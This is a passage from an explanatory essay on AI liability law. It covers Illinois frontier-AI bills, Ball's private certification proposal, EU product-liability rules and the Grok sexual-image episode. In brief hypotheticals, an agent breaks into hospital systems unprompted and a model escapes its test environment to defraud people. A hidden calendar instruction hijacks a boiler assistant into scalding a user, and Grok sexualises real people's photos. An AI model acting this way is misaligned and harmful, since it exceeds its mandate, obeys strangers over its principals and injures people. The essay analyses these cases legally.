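The law would also deem a developer compliant if it took one of several other steps. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. The text requires only that the developer "agrees to be bound", with no stated requirement that it keep the agreement. Alternatively, it could sign an agreement that lets a federal agency study its models, evaluate their risks and publish information about those already released. Following another state's similar framework would also count.

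OpenAI had already proposed a similar idea to California. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom under the heading *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

The Illinois shield would disappear if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if the federal rules offered no shield of their own.

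### A careless developer and a model that acts alone

Suppose a developer that has fallen behind schedule skips a test its competitors run to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer never promised that test in its published protocol. A terrorist uses the model to make such a weapon and kills 200 people. At trial, the victims' families prove that any careful developer would have run the test, found the danger and fixed it.

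In an ordinary negligence case, that would greatly help the families win. Under SB 3444 they would lose, because the developer was careless but not reckless. The developer can say it did not know about the danger, since it never ran the test that would have revealed it.

If the attack had killed 99 people, injured nobody else and done little damage to property, the shield would not apply, and the families could sue for negligence. A supporter could defend the threshold by arguing that only enormous claims threaten to bankrupt a large developer. But the attacker can never pay claims that large, so the families would lose the only defendant with substantial money.

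The part of SB 3444 about conduct without human intervention covers more than downstream misuse. If a business gave an AI agent routine work, and the agent broke into hospital computers on its own and caused the deaths of more than 100 patients, there might be no criminal user to punish. The bill would still protect the developer unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

If a terrorist had instead directed the model through every step of the same attack, the human involvement would take the deaths outside the definition of critical harm, and the developer would have no shield. The developer therefore gets more protection when its model acts alone than when a criminal misuses it, which is the reverse of what the case for regulating end uses would suggest.

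An Illinois statute also can't govern every claim. A disaster on this scale would probably have victims in several states, and some might be able to sue under the law of a state with no shield. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would override such state claims.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

OpenAI testified for SB 3444. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* quotes company spokesperson Jamie Radice as saying that such approaches focus on reducing serious risks while allowing people and businesses in Illinois to use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework.

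The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for uniform safety rules than for immunity. Illinois could have accepted compliance with California's or Europe's rules without barring any lawsuits.

WIRED, excerpted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*, described OpenAI's support as a change of strategy, because the company had until then mostly opposed bills that could have made AI developers liable. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told WIRED that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence about SB 3444, because the question, as he described it, didn't mention the conditions companies would have to meet.

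Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", objecting that developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, such as intent or recklessness.

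Lior's comparison depends on treating frontier AI as one of those activities, which courts have not done. Weil's objection holds even if courts never do. Large developers were already publishing much of what SB 3444 would have required for immunity, and California and New York had passed laws on the subject in late 2025, so Illinois would have given up its residents' negligence claims in exchange for very little new information.

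Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, opposed the bill. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, since reckless developers would remain liable, but Anthropic was right that the bill would excuse careless ones.

### The rival Illinois bills

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Chatbot providers with at least $25 million in annual revenue would need a plan for protecting children if minors were likely to use their chatbot and it had at least a million monthly users.

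SB 3261 would require companies to plan for the risks of a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and would let the attorney general seek penalties from companies that break the rules. Munis reports that the bill would make developers liable when a model causes one of these injuries, but the text does not create such a claim.

SB 3444 made little progress. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *AI Model Safety* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On 22 May 2026 it sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next.

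That same month, legislators passed a third bill, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (Schweikert, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, now law |
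|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the two companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Safety plan | Optional, in return for the shield | Compulsory for the largest developers | Compulsory for the largest developers |
| Outside audit | Optional | Every year | Every year |
| Main sanction | Loss of the shield | Up to $1 million per violation, or $50,000 for chatbot providers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
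| Victim's negligence claim | Fails unless the developer was reckless or acted on purpose | Unaffected | Preserved expressly |

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

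The law gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". A victim could still sue for negligence and might use a published audit as evidence that the developer ignored its own safeguards. Under SB 3444, safety documents would have helped the developer defeat such a claim.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 also weakens the case for giving developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. The company backed compulsory disclosure and audits without receiving a liability shield. A legislature can require publication, even if OpenAI would perhaps have published less voluntarily.

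TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. Neither side fully answered the other, because an experienced auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan without knowing whether the plan was any good.

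### Ball's licensed certifiers

Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private organisations both write the standards and check compliance. A legislature would create a government commission to license these certifiers, preferably several. Developers could choose whether to join. A certifier would assess a developer's safety and security and audit it every year. A developer that passed would be immune from all tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

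The certifier could withdraw protection from a developer that broke the certifier's standards. The commission could revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, such as one that ignored a developer's violations.

Ball thinks tort law handles customers' misuse of AI poorly because AI is becoming a technology that everything else depends on, like electricity or the telephone network. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. He imagines a world in which humans have no higher reasoning until someone finds a spring whose water gives it to them. If sellers were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water.

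Courts also ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and Ball doubts that this test would limit liability for a machine that can do almost any intellectual task. He worries that plaintiffs would sue the richest company in the chain instead of the most blameworthy one. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. If someone's use of Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest to sue in the United States, whatever its share of the blame.

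The telephone comparison is less persuasive for a chatbot, which writes new words instead of transmitting a customer's. Ball's worry about rich defendants is more persuasive when an American developer has only supplied the model for someone else's product.

His shield is narrower than SB 3444's in several ways. It would not protect a developer that was grossly negligent, reckless or deceitful. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, which can be easier to prove than recklessness. The shield would also not block civil rights or consumer protection claims, so Florida and Texas could still accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT.

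Ball would also keep developers liable for what their models do when the developers themselves are using them. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded strangers, the victims could sue. The families in the hospital example could probably sue too, because a business that gives an agent routine work has not misused it.

The plan would matter more in cases like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If OpenAI had held a certificate and a court treated the shooter's use of ChatGPT as misuse, ordinary negligence claims would fail. The plaintiffs would have to prove something worse than ordinary negligence, perhaps by relying on the allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police.

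Ball offers some weaker versions. The full shield might cover only incidents below a certain number of deaths or amount of property damage, such as $500 million. Above that level, a certified developer would have either no special protection or a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. SB 3444, by contrast, protects developers only when the harm is enormous. Another version would replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption in every case, so victims could sue but would find it harder to win. Ball accepts that some companies might then choose not to join.

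California has considered a similar idea in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some injury and property damage suits. By September 2026 OpenAI was supporting several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

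### Lenient certifiers, old standards and unpaid victims

If developers can choose their certifier, they may choose the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could take their business elsewhere.

Ball proposes making that choice risky. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer that relied on that certifier would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

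He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too severe to use often. If one certifier covered three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, so the commission might overlook failures that deserved some punishment. A legislature could add fines, or require certifiers to put down a deposit that they would forfeit for poor work. It would also have to decide whether revocation reopens claims over past harm. If it doesn't, the people whose injuries exposed the bad certifier would still be unable to sue.

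Ball expects private certifiers to update their standards faster than a legislature could, partly by using AI to design tests and monitor companies. They would assess the whole company, so a developer would not need a new certificate for each model. But he notes that companies change their models almost weekly, and his plan requires an audit only once a year. A developer could pass in January, release a much more capable model in March and keep its liability shield until somebody noticed that the old tests were no longer adequate.

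This is less of a problem for a court, which can ask what a careful developer would have done at the time of the harm. Ball would reply that judges and juries lack expertise, and that developers need to know the rules in advance. A presumption of reasonable care would be a compromise that rewards certification but lets a victim show that the certifier's standards were out of date.

None of this would compensate victims. The scam victim would lose little from the immunity because her negligence claim was already weak, but someone with a physical injury could lose a strong claim.

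Ball criticises tort law as wasteful because only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, and the rest goes on lawyers and other costs. He contrasts it with the federal vaccine injury programme, which delivers an estimated 85%. That programme limits lawsuits against manufacturers, but it also has a fund from which injured people can claim, and Ball's plan does not include one.

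## The European Union's move from regulating uses to regulating models as well

The European Union has never offered AI developers a liability shield, whereas American legislators have argued over what developers should do in return for one. Even so, the first draft of the EU's AI law would not have regulated most makers of general-purpose models.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing borrowers, it would require testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other software would face no new duties.

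### How models entered a law about uses

The draft Act relied on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its maker had in mind. Software for sorting CVs had an obvious purpose, but GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, did not, because customers could use it to write advertisements, grade essays or sort CVs. If a company adapted such a system for hiring, the draft gave the high-risk duties to that company instead of the original maker. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member states, proposed stating explicitly that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act.

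Member states then changed course, agreeing in December 2022 on a text that applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. They had started drafting these duties before ChatGPT appeared the previous week. In June 2023 the European Parliament added its own duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products.

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected to the member states' draft in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022). He argued that a developer can't guarantee that its model will be accurate and unbiased in every product other companies build with it, or decide whether a school should use software to grade essays at all. He wanted developers that sell models for high-risk uses to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training, so that the company using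 the model could test it thoroughly and take full responsibility for the results.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy raised a similar objection. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology, so the Act should regulate applications. They proposed that developers of foundation models publish model cards and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American rivals.

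Supporters of model duties replied that a company building on someone else's model often can't see the model's training data or fix its faults. If a model reveals personal data, hundreds of products built on it may do the same, and it makes little sense for each company to look for the problem separately. Rules on applications also miss some dangers, such as a model that helps someone write malicious software at home.

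Engler's plan addresses part of this, since a company that holds the model can test it. But a small firm may find a fault and not know how to fix it. Engler also conceded that his plan did nothing about deepfake pornography, harassment or disinformation, and would probably make them slightly worse by spreading models more widely. He thought no intervention at the level of the model could prevent these harms. This is largely true for models that anyone can download and retrain, but less so for models that developers run on their own servers.

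Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the following year. The three governments did not get the exemption from penalties they wanted, but the rules for ordinary models are close to the rest of what they sought. Developers of these models have only modest duties and can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

### What the Act requires

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the maker and the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. A company that sells software for assessing borrowers must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that a person can oversee it. A bank that uses the software must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to supervise it and keep its logs. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it.

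A company that adapts a general chatbot for a high-risk use takes on the maker's duties, as it would have under the 2021 draft. But the original maker must now normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses.

The duties on models apply whatever people use the model for:

- All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
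- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold if it is capable enough, which helps the Act cover models such as o1-mini.

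Some of the EU's requirements come close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers following the safety part of the code must decide who oversees systemic risk, who is responsible for managing it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

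The Act gives open-source developers two exceptions. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence does not have to provide the documentation for regulators and other companies, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The second exception covers free and open-source AI systems, as distinct from models, unless they fall under the bans, the high-risk rules or the disclosure rules.

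The Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules unchanged, so a model repository keeps the conditional exemption for hosting.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and added a ban on certain systems that make sexual images.

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
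|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI for child abuse material and intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
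| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The omnibus also softened companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now support employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

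The Commission's AI Office enforces the model duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The omnibus also put the office in charge of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. The office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and order them to explain how their systems work.

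It has few people to do this. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began. National regulators, who will police most high-risk uses, were further behind. By March 2026, more than six months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

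The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and who want the EU to be able to check those claims. This is a fair criticism of the model duties so far, because a regulator that relies on a company's own test results may learn of a problem only after the company does.

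People can complain to the AI Office, but the Act gives them no right to damages.

### Compensation

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people harmed by AI sue. It covered claims based on fault, which resemble negligence claims. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The directive would not have created a new ground for suing. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

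The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that support the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring such rules back. She quotes a Green member of Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The example is odd because Europe is about to treat AI systems much as it treats chargers.

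The change comes from the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May. A victim must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

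**Software as a product.** The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. American courts have left that question open. Under the directive's preamble, however, information is not a product, so a chatbot company might argue that a dangerous answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that kind of argument in a case about a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the preamble names AI systems as software and a victim can blame the system that produced the answer. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

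**Losses covered.** Under the directive, victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. They can't claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone, so the scam victim from the opening example would get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes, and the directive would not change that. However, a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault.

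The withdrawn directive could have helped more with such losses, but the scam victim would still have needed a national law that compensates purely financial loss. French law does this more readily than German law.

A victim who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim prove a defect, but victims can't rely on the Act's high-risk rules until those rules apply. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can contest all these presumptions.

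The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software doesn't qualify just because users pay no money for it. A company that takes users' personal data in return is usually acting commercially, and one that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may be too.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December. Austria will probably miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. EU law doesn't generally let one private party enforce a directive against another, so people injured in Austria may have to rely on the older law for a while.

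### A fine-tuned model and a scalded customer

Suppose a Dutch heating company pays an American developer for a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it, training it further on the company's own examples. In 2027 the company sells the result under its own name as an assistant that controls a home boiler. The assistant uses a customer's calendar to determine when she will be home. One morning it heats the water to 75°C, and she is badly scalded in the shower.

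The AI Act gives her little guidance on who should pay. The heating company probably isn't the developer of a general-purpose model under the Act, because under Commission guidance a company that fine-tunes a model normally becomes a developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the heating company is the assistant's manufacturer. If the assistant is defective, the company is liable even if it was careful and the fault came from the developer's model. The company can't exclude that liability in its terms of service, and a warning in the manual isn't enough to make an unsafe product safe.

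The developer is also liable if the model was itself defective and made the assistant defective. That depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the scald | Heating company | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The heating company's training examples treated 75°C as a normal setting | Liable | Not liable, because its model was sound |
| The model already had a habit of obeying instructions hidden in text it reads, and a stranger hid one in a calendar invitation | Liable | Also liable if a court considers the model itself defective |
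| The same thing happened with a model that a university had published free, outside any commercial activity | Liable | Not liable |
| An ex-partner removed the boiler's temperature limiter and chose the setting himself | Probably not liable, because the assistant may have had no defect | Probably not liable |

If both firms are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. She can also sue the American developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU, if there is one.

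The developer's best defence in the calendar case is that the heating company designed the assistant badly. The company let a model that reads strangers' messages control a boiler, and the company set no maximum temperature. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The customer could reply that a model sold for use in other products should be able to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. If every model on the market has this weakness, a court may find it easier to blame the missing temperature limit.

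Once the customer has proved that a defect contributed to her injury, Article 13 does not let either firm pay less because a third party, here the stranger, also contributed. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. The customer's own carelessness can reduce the firms' liability, for instance if she ignored an update that would have fixed the fault.

In Texas, by contrast, another person's misuse can defeat a claim under the state's AI Act. But Article 13 doesn't make developers liable for every crime that involves their models. A court must first find a defect, and it considers only uses that the maker could reasonably foresee. Those include some misuse, but the preamble's examples are distracted machine operators and children, not criminals. A victim whose attacker used a chatbot to plan the attack would have to show that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot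 to refuse such help. If she showed this and proved that the defect contributed to her injury, the company could not reduce her damages by blaming the attacker.

The heating company is a manufacturer even if its fine-tuning barely changed the model. The extent of the change matters more when someone alters a finished product and puts it back on the market. If the alteration is a "substantial modification" made outside the original maker's control, whoever made it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it doesn't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the danger. Removing a chatbot's safeguards and then selling it would probably meet that test.

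A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers will find it harder to deny responsibility for the changes, because "control" includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises. The position is less clear for a developer that publishes weights under a licence allowing people to alter them. If a hobbyist removes the safeguards and uploads the result for free, anyone harmed by it may have nobody to sue under the directive, because the hobbyist is not running a business and the developer can argue that its own version was safe.

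### Did regulating uses fail?

European lawmakers kept their rules on uses when they added duties on models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still introduces the law as a set of rules on "specific uses of AI". The assumption that the maker of an AI system could name its purpose in advance failed, but most of the high-risk duties can't have failed in practice because they have not yet applied.

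The postponement gives some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning that rules on uses can be the heavier burden. The duties on models apply to far fewer companies and took effect a year after the Act did. The duties on high-risk uses needed technical standards and working regulators across the EU, and neither was ready in time. In the omnibus, the EU blamed those delays for making compliance more burdensome than expected, but did not conclude that the duties themselves were a mistake.

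The newest ban covers companies as well as users, because lawmakers thought rules for users were not enough. It forbids people to use AI deliberately to make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of someone without consent. It also forbids companies to market a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless they have taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Those measures must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards.

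The image generator company that would probably escape liability under the Texas AI Act would be in a weaker position in Europe, where its logs would be strong evidence against it. The omnibus sets a standard of what is reasonable for each system, and takes into account that a developer has fewer ways to correct misuse after an open-source release. But a company that runs the generator on its own website can filter requests and close accounts, so it would have little excuse for failing to act against misuse.

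The French, German and Italian governments were right that much of the risk from AI depends on how people apply it. That is a good reason to regulate banks, employers and hospitals, but it doesn't show that developers should have no duties. Europe's experience also can't show whether rules on uses would protect people adequately if developers had a liability shield, because people in Europe may still be able to sue them.

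## Two tests of holding only the user responsible: Grok's images and autonomous agents

Two series of events in 2026 challenged the idea that the law should pursue users, not providers. In the first, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make more sexual pictures of real women than any police force could investigate. In the second, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, broke into other organisations' computers without being told to.

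### The pictures on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought the social network X in March 2025 and runs Grok there through a public account. A user could reply to someone's photograph, mention the account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. In late December 2025 X made this kind of editing easier. Users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent underwear, and the women found the results underneath their own posts. Musk joined in by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

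The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the largest estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute. It also estimated that about 23,000 appeared to show children. This second figure is less precise because the sample would have contained only about a hundred such images, and chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women, and estimated 1.8 million among the 4.4 million images posted over nine days.

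Neither figure is a count of crimes. The Center counted images of people in swimwear and did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so its total includes images of invented people and of adults who wanted pictures of themselves. Even if only 1% of the images in that total were unlawful, there would be 30,000 unlawful images in 11 days.

On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X said that it removes such material, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police where necessary. Howard and Perault recommend that the law take a similar approach.

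Within a week xAI was changing the tool anyway. On 9 January it allowed only paying subscribers to make image requests to Grok's public account. The British prime minister's office called this insulting, saying it turned making unlawful pictures into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers, and that X would block such requests in places where the results were illegal.

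After the fix, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The tests were small, but they show that xAI had restricted the public account more effectively than the chatbot.

### What the Take It Down Act punishes

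The main American statute on such pictures is an end-use law. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the picture is real or a realistic fake. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that publication caused harm or was meant to, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the person had not willingly exposed in public what it depicts. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime.

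The Act counts an image as "intimate" only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct. It would not cover a fake bikini picture of Dr Reed, the dentist from the earlier examples, however much the picture humiliated her. It would also not cover many of the pictures Grok made.

The Act also doesn't prohibit making a picture. If a former patient uses Grok's private app to make a fake nude of Dr Reed and shows it to nobody, he hasn't broken the Act. (Older federal laws already forbid making sexually explicit fakes of a real child.) In January 2026 the Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, and sent it to the House. The bill would let victims sue the people responsible for sexual forgeries for at least $150,000.

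When Grok posts an image from its own public account, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for publishing it. If the former patient types his request under Dr Reed's photograph, he asks for the picture but Grok's account posts it. A prosecutor could probably still charge him, since federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a crime as if he had committed it himself. xAI could argue that it published nothing "knowingly", because no employee saw the picture before it appeared. That is a reasonable reading of a criminal statute, but it fits poorly with the company's claim that its users are the ones uploading illegal content.

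The Act's 48-hour removal duty for platforms also covers identical copies they know about. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. It plainly covers X, a forum for users' posts, but probably not a standalone chatbot app. Congress gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so X did not yet have to meet the 48-hour deadline in January. Even if the duty had applied then, it would not have stopped Grok from making a second picture of Dr Reed in a different pose. She would have had to find that picture herself and send another request.

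### Pursuing users and pursuing the company

Britain went furthest in criminalising what users do. Sharing fake intimate images was already a crime there, and in 2025 Parliament also made it a crime to create one of an adult or to ask someone else to, but ministers did not bring the new offence into force until February 2026. It covers the former patient who keeps his picture private, and the British definition of an intimate image includes images of people wearing only underwear.

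British regulators also investigated the companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It said in February that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service, which uses the same model, created illegal images, because the Act covers chatbots only in some circumstances. The government promised to close this gap, and the data protection regulator began its own investigation of X and xAI.

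The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the network. In February, French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation that they had widened to include sexual deepfakes. In March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop making images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed.

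California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a letter two days later demanding that it stop creating and distributing the pictures. Texas took no action against Musk over Grok, as Klibanoff noted, and the state's AI Act would have given xAI a defence based on other people's misuse of Grok.

Victims also sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok kept making sexual pictures of her after she complained, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Another woman filed a proposed class action in California in January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that someone they knew had used xAI's technology to make sexual images from their photographs.

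### Why the company was easier to stop

Many of Grok's users were far easier to trace than the fraudster in the scam example, because they made their requests in public and X held their account details. The problem is how many of them there were. An investigator would have to identify the person behind each account, who might live abroad, and establish that the woman in the picture was real and had not agreed to it. If that took ten hours a picture, 30,000 unlawful pictures would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 170 people. Some users made many pictures, so there would be fewer cases than pictures, but even with a generous allowance for this, there would be far more cases than prosecutors could bring. Criminal law can punish the worst offenders and deter some of the others, but it could not have stopped people from making these pictures on such a scale in January.

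xAI could change the rules for every account at once, and did. A defender of user-only liability might take comfort from this, since the company restricted Grok before any court had ruled against it. But the restrictions followed threats from governments, and governments were threatening the company. Under the White House's proposed limit on the states, Bonta could have argued that he was enforcing general laws, or that xAI had broken the law itself by making the pictures, but the company would have had a federal defence to raise before it changed anything.

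The restrictions stopped an adult from asking for a harmless beach picture of herself, and they would also block some satire of politicians. That is a much smaller loss than Howard predicted from developer liability, because xAI only had to stop one conspicuous kind of picture that its own account was posting in public. It did not have to withdraw its general-purpose model or foresee every misuse. As Stan noted, ChatGPT and Gemini already refused to undress people.

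Grok is also a hard case for the law on hosts because xAI developed the model, deployed it and owned the network that displayed the results. If the former patient makes a fake nude of Dr Reed with another company's software and uploads it to X, X is an ordinary host. If he asks Grok for the picture instead, the request is his, but the nudity comes from xAI's model, so the Section 230 argument that someone else provided the content is weak. If he then saves Grok's picture and posts it again from his own account, X can again argue that it is hosting a user's post, although its owner's software made the picture.

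### Break-ins that nobody ordered

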